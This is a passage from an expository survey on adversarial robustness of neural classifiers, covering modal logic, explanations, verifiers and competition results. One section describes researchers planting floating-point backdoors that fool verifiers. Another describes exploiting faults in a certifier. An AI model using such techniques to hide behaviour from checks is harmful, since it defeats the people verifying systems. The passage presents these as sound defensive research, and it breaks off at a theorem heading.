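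Another of their examples shows that testing for one kind of error can miss the other. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates is almost perfect on randomly drawn test points. An attacker can create an ordinary adversarial example by sliding a point along the outer sphere, moving some of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere. An attacker can also add length to a point on the inner sphere in the ignored coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's output. The first attack fails on points from the inner sphere, and the second fails on points from the outer sphere.

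For real networks, both the 2019 paper and Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, which was then the only image task on which networks had become robust to fairly large changes. Given a test digit, their program finds the closest match among rotated and shifted copies of training digits from other classes. It then makes the test digit more like that copy, within the permitted distance. The program doesn't use the network under attack, so the same images can test every network.

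To find out whether the ground truth had changed, Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The attack that changes as few pixels as possible succeeded on 55 of 100 images, and its successful attempts changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Under L∞, the success rate was 21% at a distance of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. One author also altered 50 digits by hand with an image editor, and at 0.4 this succeeded 88% of the time. The high rate makes sense because a distance of 0.4 allows a white stroke to fade to 0.6 and black background to rise to 0.4, which leaves little contrast between old strokes and new ones.

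The team then compared the networks' outputs with the new human labels, using only the successful attacks. At an L∞ distance of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images, and a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. At 0.4, the undefended network agreed on 51%. A defence called Binary-ABS, which had kept 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks at that distance, agreed on 8%. These percentages rest on a few dozen images at most, but each of the robust networks did worse than the undefended one in every comparison. In a further test, networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often.

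The clearest case is a certified network. For 87% of the MNIST test images, a proof guarantees that the network returns the original image's correct class on every image within an L∞ distance of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, the network returned the original class 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest. It agreed with the human labels on 63% of these images, and on only 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof is valid, but it establishes □p, which at this distance can hold even when the true class has changed.

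Tramèr and colleagues explain why such a network can still score well on the test set. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the dataset contains hardly any pairs of close images with different classes. Some features are also far more reliable in the dataset than in the world. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and small changes barely affect it, but people don't recognise an 8 that way. The team tried to counter this by training networks against small rotations and shifts followed by L∞ noise, which amounts to training for □ʳ□ⁿp. These networks agreed with people more often than those trained on noise alone, but less often than the undefended network.

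The 2019 paper and the paper by Tramèr and colleagues report largely the same human study, by the same five people, so neither independently confirms the other. Later work has mostly accepted the phenomenon and looked for a defence. In 2023, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* reported that no method yet improved robustness to invariance-based examples while preserving robustness to ordinary ones. Related research studies large changes to an input that leave the network's classification the same. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), nobody had yet studied this setting with the established methods for measuring human judgement under controlled changes, so the gap between people and networks there remains largely unmeasured.

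Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing the norm in □ with one version of human similarity is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They call a distance aligned with the ground truth if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anybody could build a perfect classifier by assigning each new input the class of the nearest example.

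Alignment is a much stronger condition than a robustness statement needs, so the result is less discouraging than it looks. Alignment requires each picture of a 7 to be closer to every other 7, however differently written, than to any 1, whereas □p₇ only requires the changes it covers to be harmless. A tester can know that small rotations are harmless without having a perfect classifier. People could also specify, by labelling, which region around an input counts as similar.

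### False alarms in verification

A ball that contains inputs with a different ground truth can also make a good classifier look bad. In the running example with ε = 1.5, □*low* is false at 4.8 only because of the inputs between 6 and 6.3, for which the classifier correctly outputs "high". It wrongly outputs "low" from just above 5 up to 6, but these inputs count in favour of robustness because □p requires the same output throughout the ball, even where the ground truth has changed.

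Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, set out to measure how often this happens. They used αβ-CROWN, which tries to prove □p at an image or find a counterexample, a nearby image that the network classifies differently. A domain expert may assign an image more than one acceptable label, since some digits can be read in two ways. A counterexample is a false positive if the network's class for it is among the expert's labels, and a true positive otherwise.

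No expert could label thousands of counterexamples, so the team used an ensemble of other networks instead. For MNIST, the ensemble had nine classifiers, and a label counted as acceptable if at least three chose it. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the ensemble had thirteen classifiers and the threshold was four. Where no label reached the threshold, the team lowered it. They ran the program on three networks for each dataset with 1,000 randomly chosen images, at distances of 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10.

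The paper reports false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. Its tables show that these figures cover only the smallest network in each group, at a distance of 0.03. Over all the networks, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for MNIST (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for CIFAR-10 (3.4%) were false positives.

Afzal and colleagues then checked the ensemble's classifications by hand for those two small networks. For MNIST, 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors by the network, and 44 of the 647 supposed errors were false positives. That makes 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4% (the paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its counts). The ensemble had found only 35 of the 79, and 8 of 35 for CIFAR-10. So false positives are probably more common than the ensemble's results indicate, and an ensemble of networks is a poor substitute for a person on the ambiguous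 images that matter here.

To fix this, the team lets the network return any label that the ensemble accepts for the original image. If the ensemble accepts 1 and 7, the requirement becomes □(p₁ ∨ p₇). The same kind of disjunction would work for Leino and Fredrikson's leopards and jaguars. With this requirement, the false-positive rate for the small MNIST network at 0.03 dropped to 3.2%, but the number of images for which the program could prove the requirement rose only slightly, from 294 to 307. Over all the MNIST runs, that number rose 7%, from 1,572 to 1,682. Afzal and colleagues conclude that ordinary local robustness can be too strict. That is true, but the great majority of these networks' failures were genuine.

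### Agreement on chosen features

Distance is a natural measure for pixels but an awkward one for loan applications, where the inputs are facts such as whether somebody has a job. Here it makes more sense to ask which facts have to stay the same. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, build a modal logic on this idea. An input assigns true (1) or false (0) to each of a list of features, and for every finite set X of features there is an operator [X]:

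- M, s ⊨ [X]φ if and only if M, t ⊨ φ for every input t that has the same values as s on all features in X.

The features outside X can change freely. Agreement on X is an equivalence relation, so each [X] satisfies the axioms T, B and 4. If X is empty, no feature has to stay the same, so [∅] is the universal operator U. Enlarging X leaves fewer inputs to consider, so [X]φ implies [Y]φ whenever Y contains X.

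The language has atomic sentences for the features as well as for the classes, so it can describe an input and not just the output. This makes every [X] definable from U. For a single feature x₁, [{x₁}]φ is equivalent to

(x₁ → U(x₁ → φ)) ∧ (¬x₁ → U(¬x₁ → φ)).

Liu and Lorini give complete axioms for the logic. With a fixed finite list of features, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a formula is satisfiable (true at some input of some model). With unlimited features, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so it is believed to be harder than the corresponding problem for logics of distance, which is EXPTIME-complete.

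In their example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant has a job and either owns property or is male. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for having a job, owning property and being male, so the classifier is f = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃). A woman with a job and property is the input (1, 1, 0), which f accepts. Keeping features 1 and 2 fixed guarantees acceptance, because f accepts both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so [{x₁, x₂}]*accept* is true. Fixing just one of these features is not enough, because fixing only feature 1 allows (1, 0, 0) and fixing only feature 2 allows (0, 1, 0), both of which f rejects. Changing feature 1 alone or feature 2 alone therefore reverses the decision, while changing feature 3 alone does not.

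By Law 4, if [{x₁, x₂}]*accept* is true of one applicant, it is true of everyone who has the same values for those two features, so the same reason secures the loan for all of them. If similarity is instead defined by a norm ball, the corresponding claim can be true of one applicant and false of another inside her ball.

The choice of X also determines what kind of failure one detects. When X contains every feature except protected ones such as gender, Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if it changes although all features in X stay the same. For example, f rejects a woman with a job but no property, the input (1, 0, 0), and accepts an otherwise identical man, so its lack of robustness here is discrimination. Hornischer proposes the same relation for automated decisions. The logic can also express that the class depends only on the features in X, by requiring p → [X]p and ¬p → [X]¬p at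 every input for every class p. If the bank's form also asks for an address, which f ignores, then f meets this condition for x₁, x₂ and x₃. It is then globally robust to changes of address without being constant.

### Explanations and adversarial changes

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the class, and it explains why the input has that class. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the class, and it explains why the input does not have another class. A set is minimal if no proper subset of it would do. For (1, 1, 0), the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}, and the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2}. For (1, 1, 1), a man with a job and property, the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}.

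Each list determines the other. A hitting set of a family of sets is a set that shares at least one element with every member of the family. The general result is:

- The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones.
- The contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones.

To see why, suppose that X secures the class and that changing the features in Y can alter it. If X and Y had no feature in common, one could alter the class by changing Y while keeping X fixed, contradicting the assumption about X. So X must hit every such Y. Conversely, suppose X hits every set whose change can alter the class. Altering the class would then require changing a feature in X, so fixing X prevents it. Exchanging the roles of X and Y gives the second half. The duality comes from the relation between □ and ◇, since Y can alter class p at s exactly when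 [F∖Y]p is false at s, where F∖Y contains all features outside Y.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved the first version for classifiers, building on a theorem from the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems. Their explanations are combinations of feature values that guarantee a particular class for any input that contains them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established the version used above, which applies to a single input.

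As *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains, changing the n features in a contrastive explanation yields an adversarial example, an input with a different class at L0 distance at most n. Under L0 with the condition "at most n", □p is therefore equivalent to the conjunction of [F∖Y]p for all sets Y of n features. The applicant (1, 1, 0) is not robust even for n = 1. The applicant (0, 0, 0) is robustly rejected for n = 1, because changing any one feature still leaves the applicant without a loan.

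For images, fixing some pixels and letting all the others vary without limit is rarely informative, because changing enough pixels can almost always change the class. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, therefore combine the two kinds of similarity by requiring t to agree with s on X and lie within distance ε of s. The combined relation is reflexive and symmetric but generally not transitive, so law 4 no longer holds in general, but the same proof still establishes the duality.

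Their example has three real-valued features and assigns class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1), with no limit on the distance, guaranteeing class 1 requires fixing all three features. Within an L1 distance of 1 (the sum of the sizes of the individual changes), fixing x₁ alone is enough, because 4x₁ stays at 4 and x₂ + x₃ can rise to at most 3.

Under this definition, any program that searches for adversarial examples can also compute explanations, provided it can hold chosen features fixed and always finds an example if one exists. The procedure of Huang and Marques-Silva starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, it runs the program to check whether an adversarial example now exists within ε. If one does, it fixes that feature again; otherwise it leaves the feature free. The features still fixed at the end form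 an abductive explanation. The procedure runs the program once per feature, or 784 times for an MNIST digit, so its speed depends mainly on how long each run takes.

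## Certifying that a robustness statement holds for a network

A short calculation with the score formula can establish □*high* at 7.2 in the running example, which test runs alone cannot do. With ε = 1, the nearby inputs lie between 6.2 and 8.2. For all of them, x − 6 is above 0.2, x − 8.5 is below −0.3 and x − 8.6 is below −0.4. The product of the two negative factors is above 0.12, so the score is above 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, and the output is "high" on the whole interval. Verifiers are programs that do this kind of calculation for neural networks, and the proofs they find are certificates.

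### From the truth clause to a query

Suppose the network picks the class with the highest score. The margin of class p at x, written m(x), is the score of p minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means that the output is p. The fixed-distance clause for □p then becomes:

- M, s ⊨ □p if and only if no input x in X satisfies both d(s, x) < ε and m(x) ≤ 0.

This version counts a tie as a failure, as does *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), which requires the intended class to score strictly higher than every other. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) accepts ties, requiring only m(x) ≥ 0, and uses the closed ball (distance at most ε).

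Deciding whether such an x exists is a satisfiability problem. Its constraints describe the ball, the network's arithmetic and the unwanted outcome, and any solution is an adversarial example. So □p holds exactly when the constraints are unsatisfiable.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, fit this query into the usual scheme of formal verification. The scheme has a system S, an environment E in which the system operates, and a specification φ, and the problem is to check that S satisfies φ in E, written S ∥ E ⊨ φ. Here the system is the network, the environment is the attacker and the specification is robustness. The network fails at x if some input x* meets three constraints:

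- Admissibility: x* belongs to the set of allowed inputs.
- Distance: x* is within a bound α of x, on some chosen measure.
- Target behaviour: the network behaves differently at x* in a specified way, for example by assigning another class.

In modal terms, admissibility fixes the input space, the distance constraint fixes the similarity relation, and the target behaviour is a formula ¬φ, so the network fails at x exactly when ◇¬φ is true there. One can also look for the smallest distance α at which the network fails; □p is true for every ε up to α and false for every larger ε. Dreossi and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the network's constants from those who can only observe its outputs, but a certificate covers both because it shows that the ball contains no input on which the network fails.

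### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier receives a network, an input s, a distance ε and a class p, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Measured against the fixed-distance clause, with the definitions that Szász and colleagues use:

- A verifier is sound if M, s ⊨ □p whenever it returns "true".
- A verifier is complete if it returns "true" whenever M, s ⊨ □p.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues point out that even a heuristic search for adversarial examples is complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, because it cannot find any where none exist. It is not sound, because it can miss some that do exist, just as random sampling usually misses the pocket in the running example. The answer "false" requires less trust in the program,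 since anybody can run the network on the counterexample, though a person might still consider that counterexample a false positive.

### Bounding the margin

Most verifiers are built for networks with the activation function ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A tiny example has inputs x₁ and x₂ and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which serve as the scores of classes p and q. The margin of p is h₁ − h₂. At s = (1, 1) the scores are 2 and 0, so the output is p with a margin of 2. The closed L∞ ball around s contains the inputs whose coordinates both lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

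The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, pushes ranges through the network one operation at a time. For ε up to 1:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 2 − 2ε and 2 + 2ε, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −2ε and 2ε.
2. h₁ therefore lies between 2 − 2ε and 2 + 2ε, and h₂ between 0 and 2ε.
3. The margin is at least (2 − 2ε) − 2ε = 2 − 4ε.

This bound is positive only for ε under 0.5, so for larger values the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which occur at different inputs, (1 − ε, 1 − ε) and (1 + ε, 1 − ε) respectively.

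Linear bounds do better by keeping track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. Throughout the ball, h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂. Between −2ε and 2ε, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two endpoints, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. Subtracting this from h₁ gives

m(x) ≥ x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − ε.

The right-hand side is smallest when both coordinates are 1 − ε, where it equals 2 − 3ε, so the bound certifies every ε below 2/3. Verifiers such as CROWN and DeepPoly propagate linear bounds of this type through many layers. Both are sound in real-number arithmetic but incomplete.

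### Splitting into cases

The remaining looseness comes from the kink in h₂, where x₁ = x₂. Splitting the ball there removes it:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 2 − 2ε.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂, which is also at least 2 − 2ε.

The margin is thus positive for every ε < 1. At ε = 1 the closed ball contains (1, 0), where both scores are 1. The strict clause excludes that point, so □p still holds at ε = 1, but it fails for every larger ε. A single split raises the certified distance from 2/3 to 1, which is exact.

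Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier finds quickly computed bounds for the whole ball and stops if they prove a positive margin. Otherwise it splits the problem, either on the sign of an undecided ReLU or by cutting the input region in two, and repeats the process on each part. Once every ReLU in a part has a known sign, the network is linear there, and linear programming can determine exactly whether the margin is positive. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks given unlimited time, but k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

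Another approach is to pass the constraints to a general-purpose solver. Each constraint h = ReLU(z) means that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Mixed-integer programming uses a variable that is 0 or 1 to represent which case holds. Reluplex, a program published by Katz and colleagues in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex lets a provisional solution violate some of the ReLU constraints, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only if the repairs keep failing.

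Katz and colleagues also proved that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives as the reason why much current work settles for incomplete methods. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but finding one is as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a propositional formula made of clauses such as a ∨ b ∨ ¬c, and give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each letter. Then add up two kinds of terms:

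- For each letter a, the term a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero if a is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
- For the clause a ∨ b ∨ ¬c, the term ReLU(c − a − b) is positive if a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only case in which the clause is false. For all other combinations of 0 and 1 it is zero. Other clauses have similar terms.

Let the margin of p be the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the assignments that make the formula true. Let s be the input with 0.5 everywhere, and let ε be any number above 0.5, so that the ball covers the whole input space. Then □p holds at s if and only if no assignment makes the formula true. A fast and complete verifier would therefore give a fast way to decide whether any given formula of this kind can be made true, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

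### What verifiers can do in practice

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has tested verifiers on a broad set of actual networks every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. The main track contained 3,373 queries about 467 networks, and each query had its own time limit.

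The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 queries (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108, and PyRAT third with 2,679. The results of α,β-CROWN on seven classification benchmarks were:

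| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Malware (MalBeWare) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 100% |
| Images (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 84.4% |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
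| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

Almost a third of the queries concern the small sentence classifier, and they slightly inflate the overall share. Without them it is 91%. The track also includes properties other than robustness, such as the behaviour of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to settle queries about it. The tool settled all 18 queries about VGG-16, the largest network, but only 38 of 60 in a benchmark of networks that classify small images and were trained to be certifiable. The organisers had chosen those 60 to be difficult. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network and then sampled the queries by how long it took, so 18 of the 60 were ones it had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

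The entry SuperSimple, which never splits, gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds. It refuted 1,007 properties, compared with the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544, compared with 1,982. Part of the gap comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple produced no results, but the more elaborate methods clearly help more with proofs than with refutations.

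The competition checks counterexamples but not proofs. If tools disagree, the "proved" answer is accepted unless a tool reporting a violation provides a valid counterexample. A wrong proof therefore goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, yet eight of the thirteen tools had at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94.

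### Formulas that are harder than □p

A query for □p has one unknown input, confined to a ball. The global robustness statement U(p → □p) fails if there are two inputs x and x′, anywhere in X and less than ε apart, such that x gets p and x′ does not. The query therefore needs two unknown inputs and two copies of the network, and x ranges over the whole input space. With such wide ranges, most ReLUs are undecided, so the first bounds are weak and the number of cases grows quickly. Checking global robustness is also rarely worthwhile for ordinary networks, because global robustness of the class, as Wurm puts it, "hardly ever happens at all". The check makes more sense for classifiers that can decline to answer, like the one by Leino and colleagues.

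Extra boxes do not change the type of query. □□p fails if some x near s has some x′ near it that does not get p, so the task is still to search for inputs, in this case two. But □◇p fails if there is an x near s such that every x′ near x lacks p, so its query alternates "there is" with "every". Running the network on a proposed x cannot confirm that it is a counterexample, because one must also show that every x′ near x lacks p.

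The standard query format, VNN-LIB, reflects this difference. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a single "there exist inputs such that" followed by constraints without quantifiers. This format can express U(p → □p) but not □◇p. It can express U(p → □p) because a query can declare two networks and state that they are the same one, which lets the verifier reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

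By law B, □◇p holds wherever p does, so it is informative only at inputs that do not get p. For a rejected loan applicant, it would mean that if her figures changed slightly, another slight change could still get her accepted. It can be easy to prove □◇p at an input s, because it is enough to find p-inputs whose ε-balls together cover the ε-ball around s. In the running example with ε = 1, the classifier outputs "high" at 8.4 and at 8.7. Every input within 1 of 8.55 is also within 1 of one of these two, so two runs of the classifier prove □◇*high* at 8.55. For images with n pixels, this method may need a separate p-input for each of the ball's 2ⁿ corners.

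### Four definitions of robustness

Verifiers can also check properties of the scores themselves. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions of robustness that different training methods aim for, explicitly or not. Here F(x) is the list of scores at x, and s is a training input whose true class is p.

| Definition | Requirement for every x within ε of s |
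|---|---|
| Classification robustness | p has the highest score at x |
| Strong classification robustness | the score of p at x is above a threshold η |
| Standard robustness | ‖F(x) − F(s)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖F(x) − F(s)‖ ≤ L‖x − s‖ |

Classification robustness means that □p holds at s, where p stands for the true class. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, since no other class can then score as high as p. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because ‖x − s‖ is at most ε. The converse fails, since standard robustness allows the scores to jump by δ however close x is to s.

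Neither classification property implies or follows from standard or Lipschitz robustness. Suppose a network gives an unclear digit a 51% chance of being a 7. A small perturbation that lowers this to 49% may change the class to 9, although the scores have barely changed. If a perturbation instead raises it to 91%, the class stays the same despite a large change in the scores. Casadio and colleagues regard the larger change as the real fault.

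They used the verifier Marabou to test the definitions on small networks with 30 neurons in the hidden layer, using 200 test images per dataset and an L∞ distance of 0.1. On pictures of clothing, an ordinarily trained network satisfied classification robustness for 1.5% of the images and standard robustness for 0.5%. Training for Lipschitz robustness raised these figures to 34% and 100%. On traffic signs, the same training achieved 4.5% and 97%. The high figures for standard robustness are partly due to the choice of constants. Training used L = 10, which at a distance of 0.1 permits the scores to change by only 1, while the test for standard robustness permitted a change of 10. No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for any image. A later case study, *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), also checked a weaker property, equivalent to standard robustness, in place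 of Lipschitz robustness.

Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification properties because they can impose contradictory requirements near a genuine boundary between classes. For example, two training inputs with different true classes cannot both meet the requirement if they are less than 2ε apart. This objection matters for datasets with many ambiguous inputs, but classification robustness is easy to interpret. Casadio and colleagues concede that Lipschitz robustness is the hardest of the four to interpret, since it is unclear what it means for a distance between lists of probabilities to be at most twice a distance between images.

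Class statements alone cannot express Lipschitz robustness. Multiplying both scores of the two-input network by 100 leaves every input's class unchanged. The truth clauses refer only to these classes, the input space and the distance, so every formula also keeps its truth value. But while the original network is Lipschitz robust at (1, 1) with L = 10, the new one is not, because a step from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 + t), which has L∞ size t, raises its h₁ by 200t, compared with 2t in the original.

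The same argument applies to standard and strong classification robustness, though these are easier to add to the language. Strong classification robustness needs only an atomic sentence for "the score of p is above η". Standard robustness at s needs an atomic sentence for "the scores differ from F(s) by at most δ", whose meaning depends on s. Lipschitz robustness needs such a sentence for every distance r up to ε, with Lr in place of δ, and a separate operator □ᵣ for each r. The scheme of Dreossi and colleagues avoids the problem because its target-behaviour constraint can compare two inputs directly.

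### Real numbers and deployed code

The calculations so far treat the network as a function on the real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so almost every operation rounds its result. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In the 64-bit format both give 1. The result depends on the number format and on the order of operations, which may vary with the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed at once.

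The deployed program is therefore a different classifier. If M is the model with the real-number network and M′ is the model with the program, then M, s ⊨ □p does not guarantee M′, s ⊨ □p. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its "true" answers are correct for M, and practically sound if they are correct for M′. They require the property to hold for every output that an input can produce when the order of operations varies from run to run.

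To show that the difference can be exploited, they planted backdoors in an MNIST network. One backdoor contains a neuron that computes a sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and the result determines whether the network behaves normally or misclassifies. This network has 98.11% accuracy in one number format and 0.11% in the other. Another backdoor responds to the order of addition. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network with this backdoor had 0.11% accuracy when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

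Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations, including several from the CROWN family, on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on the number format. All ten detected the easiest of the three backdoors that depend on the order of addition, four detected the next, and none detected the hardest. Missing the hardest one counts less against the verifiers, because none of the eight environments in the experiment triggered it.

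An attacker designed these networks. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, and a certificate with a spare margin should still hold. If rounding changes each score of the two-input network by at most 0.01, a real-number margin above 0.02 is enough, which reduces the certified distance only from 1 to 0.99. But somebody has to prove that error bound for the actual hardware and software, and verifiers do not normally require a spare margin. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the discrepancies as large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already presented inputs that showed two verifiers were unsound.

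Rounding also affects refutations. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so "proved" and "refuted" could both count as correct for the same query. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and a fixed reference program computes the output. If the output meets its constraints only to within 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that whether a borderline counterexample is valid still depends on the reference program.

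One remedy is to make the verifier reproduce the deployed computation. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds for sums are practically sound if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the most extreme result. They show that sorting the numbers by size does not always find this order, and suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Another option is to verify the network as a C program, where the order of operations is explicit.

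### Verified certifiers and checkable proofs

Verifiers are large programs and may contain bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier's specification is the fixed-distance clause for L2 with "at most ε".

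The certifier relies on a number L that limits how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input moves. If the margin at s is greater than εL for every rival class, no change of size ε or less can overturn the output. To find L, the program bounds how much each layer can stretch a distance and multiplies the results, which works because ReLU never increases a distance. In the two-input network, the step from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) stretches every distance by √2, and subtracting h₂ from h₁ can contribute another factor of √2, so L = 2. The margin at (1, 1) is 2, which certifies every ε under 1, and that is the best possible. At (0.5, 2) the margin of 2.5 certifies only distances under 1.25, although the nearest failure is about 1.77 away. The method is incomplete but fast, because the program computes L once and then needs only a comparison for each input. (Randomised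 smoothing, another way to certify individual outputs, relies on random noise instead.)

Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, which inspired theirs:

- The code could compute far too small a value of L for networks with small weights. To exploit this, they took an ordinary MNIST network, repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which barely affects the true L. The old certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at an L2 distance of 1.58. The team found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
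- It certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every distance. An attacker with access to the network could search for inputs that produce such a tie.
- With very small weights, rounding could make L zero.

The Dafny version avoids the rounding problem by calculating with exact fractions, but its specification still describes a network that computes with real numbers. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certification for networks that run in floating point.

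Proving a whole general-purpose verifier correct would be far more work. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature verifier. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) covers only one component of the verifier VERAPAK, the part that divides the input region.

Alternatively, the verifier can output a proof for a much simpler program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree in which each branching point is a case split and each leaf contains a short calculation that rules out a counterexample in that case. For the two-input network, the tree has one split, on the sign of x₁ − x₂, and two leaves. The checker needs to confirm only that the cases cover the whole ball and that the calculation at each leaf is correct. Researchers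 have built a checker that is itself formally proved correct. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

A proof also needs an unambiguous statement to prove. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) pointed out that the first version of VNN-LIB had no formal semantics. Neither did ONNX, the file format for the networks. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB was announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its semantics in May 2026, with a formalisation in the proof assistant Agda. Each query now declares a number type. If the type is floating-point, the query concerns the network as ONNX defines it. If the type is "real", the query's author explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network as a function on the real numbers, even if the answer may then be wrong for the deployed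 program.

Roy and colleagues could not specify what a floating-point network computes, because ONNX still has no formal semantics. They list what such a semantics must provide and define VNN-LIB relative to it. A working group has been developing a formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

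## Why fixed-distance robustness cannot hold everywhere on a connected input space

Neither class in the running example is globally robust at ε = 1 or at any smaller positive ε. A short proof shows that the same is true of every classifier that assigns more than one class on a connected input space.

### The theorem and its proof

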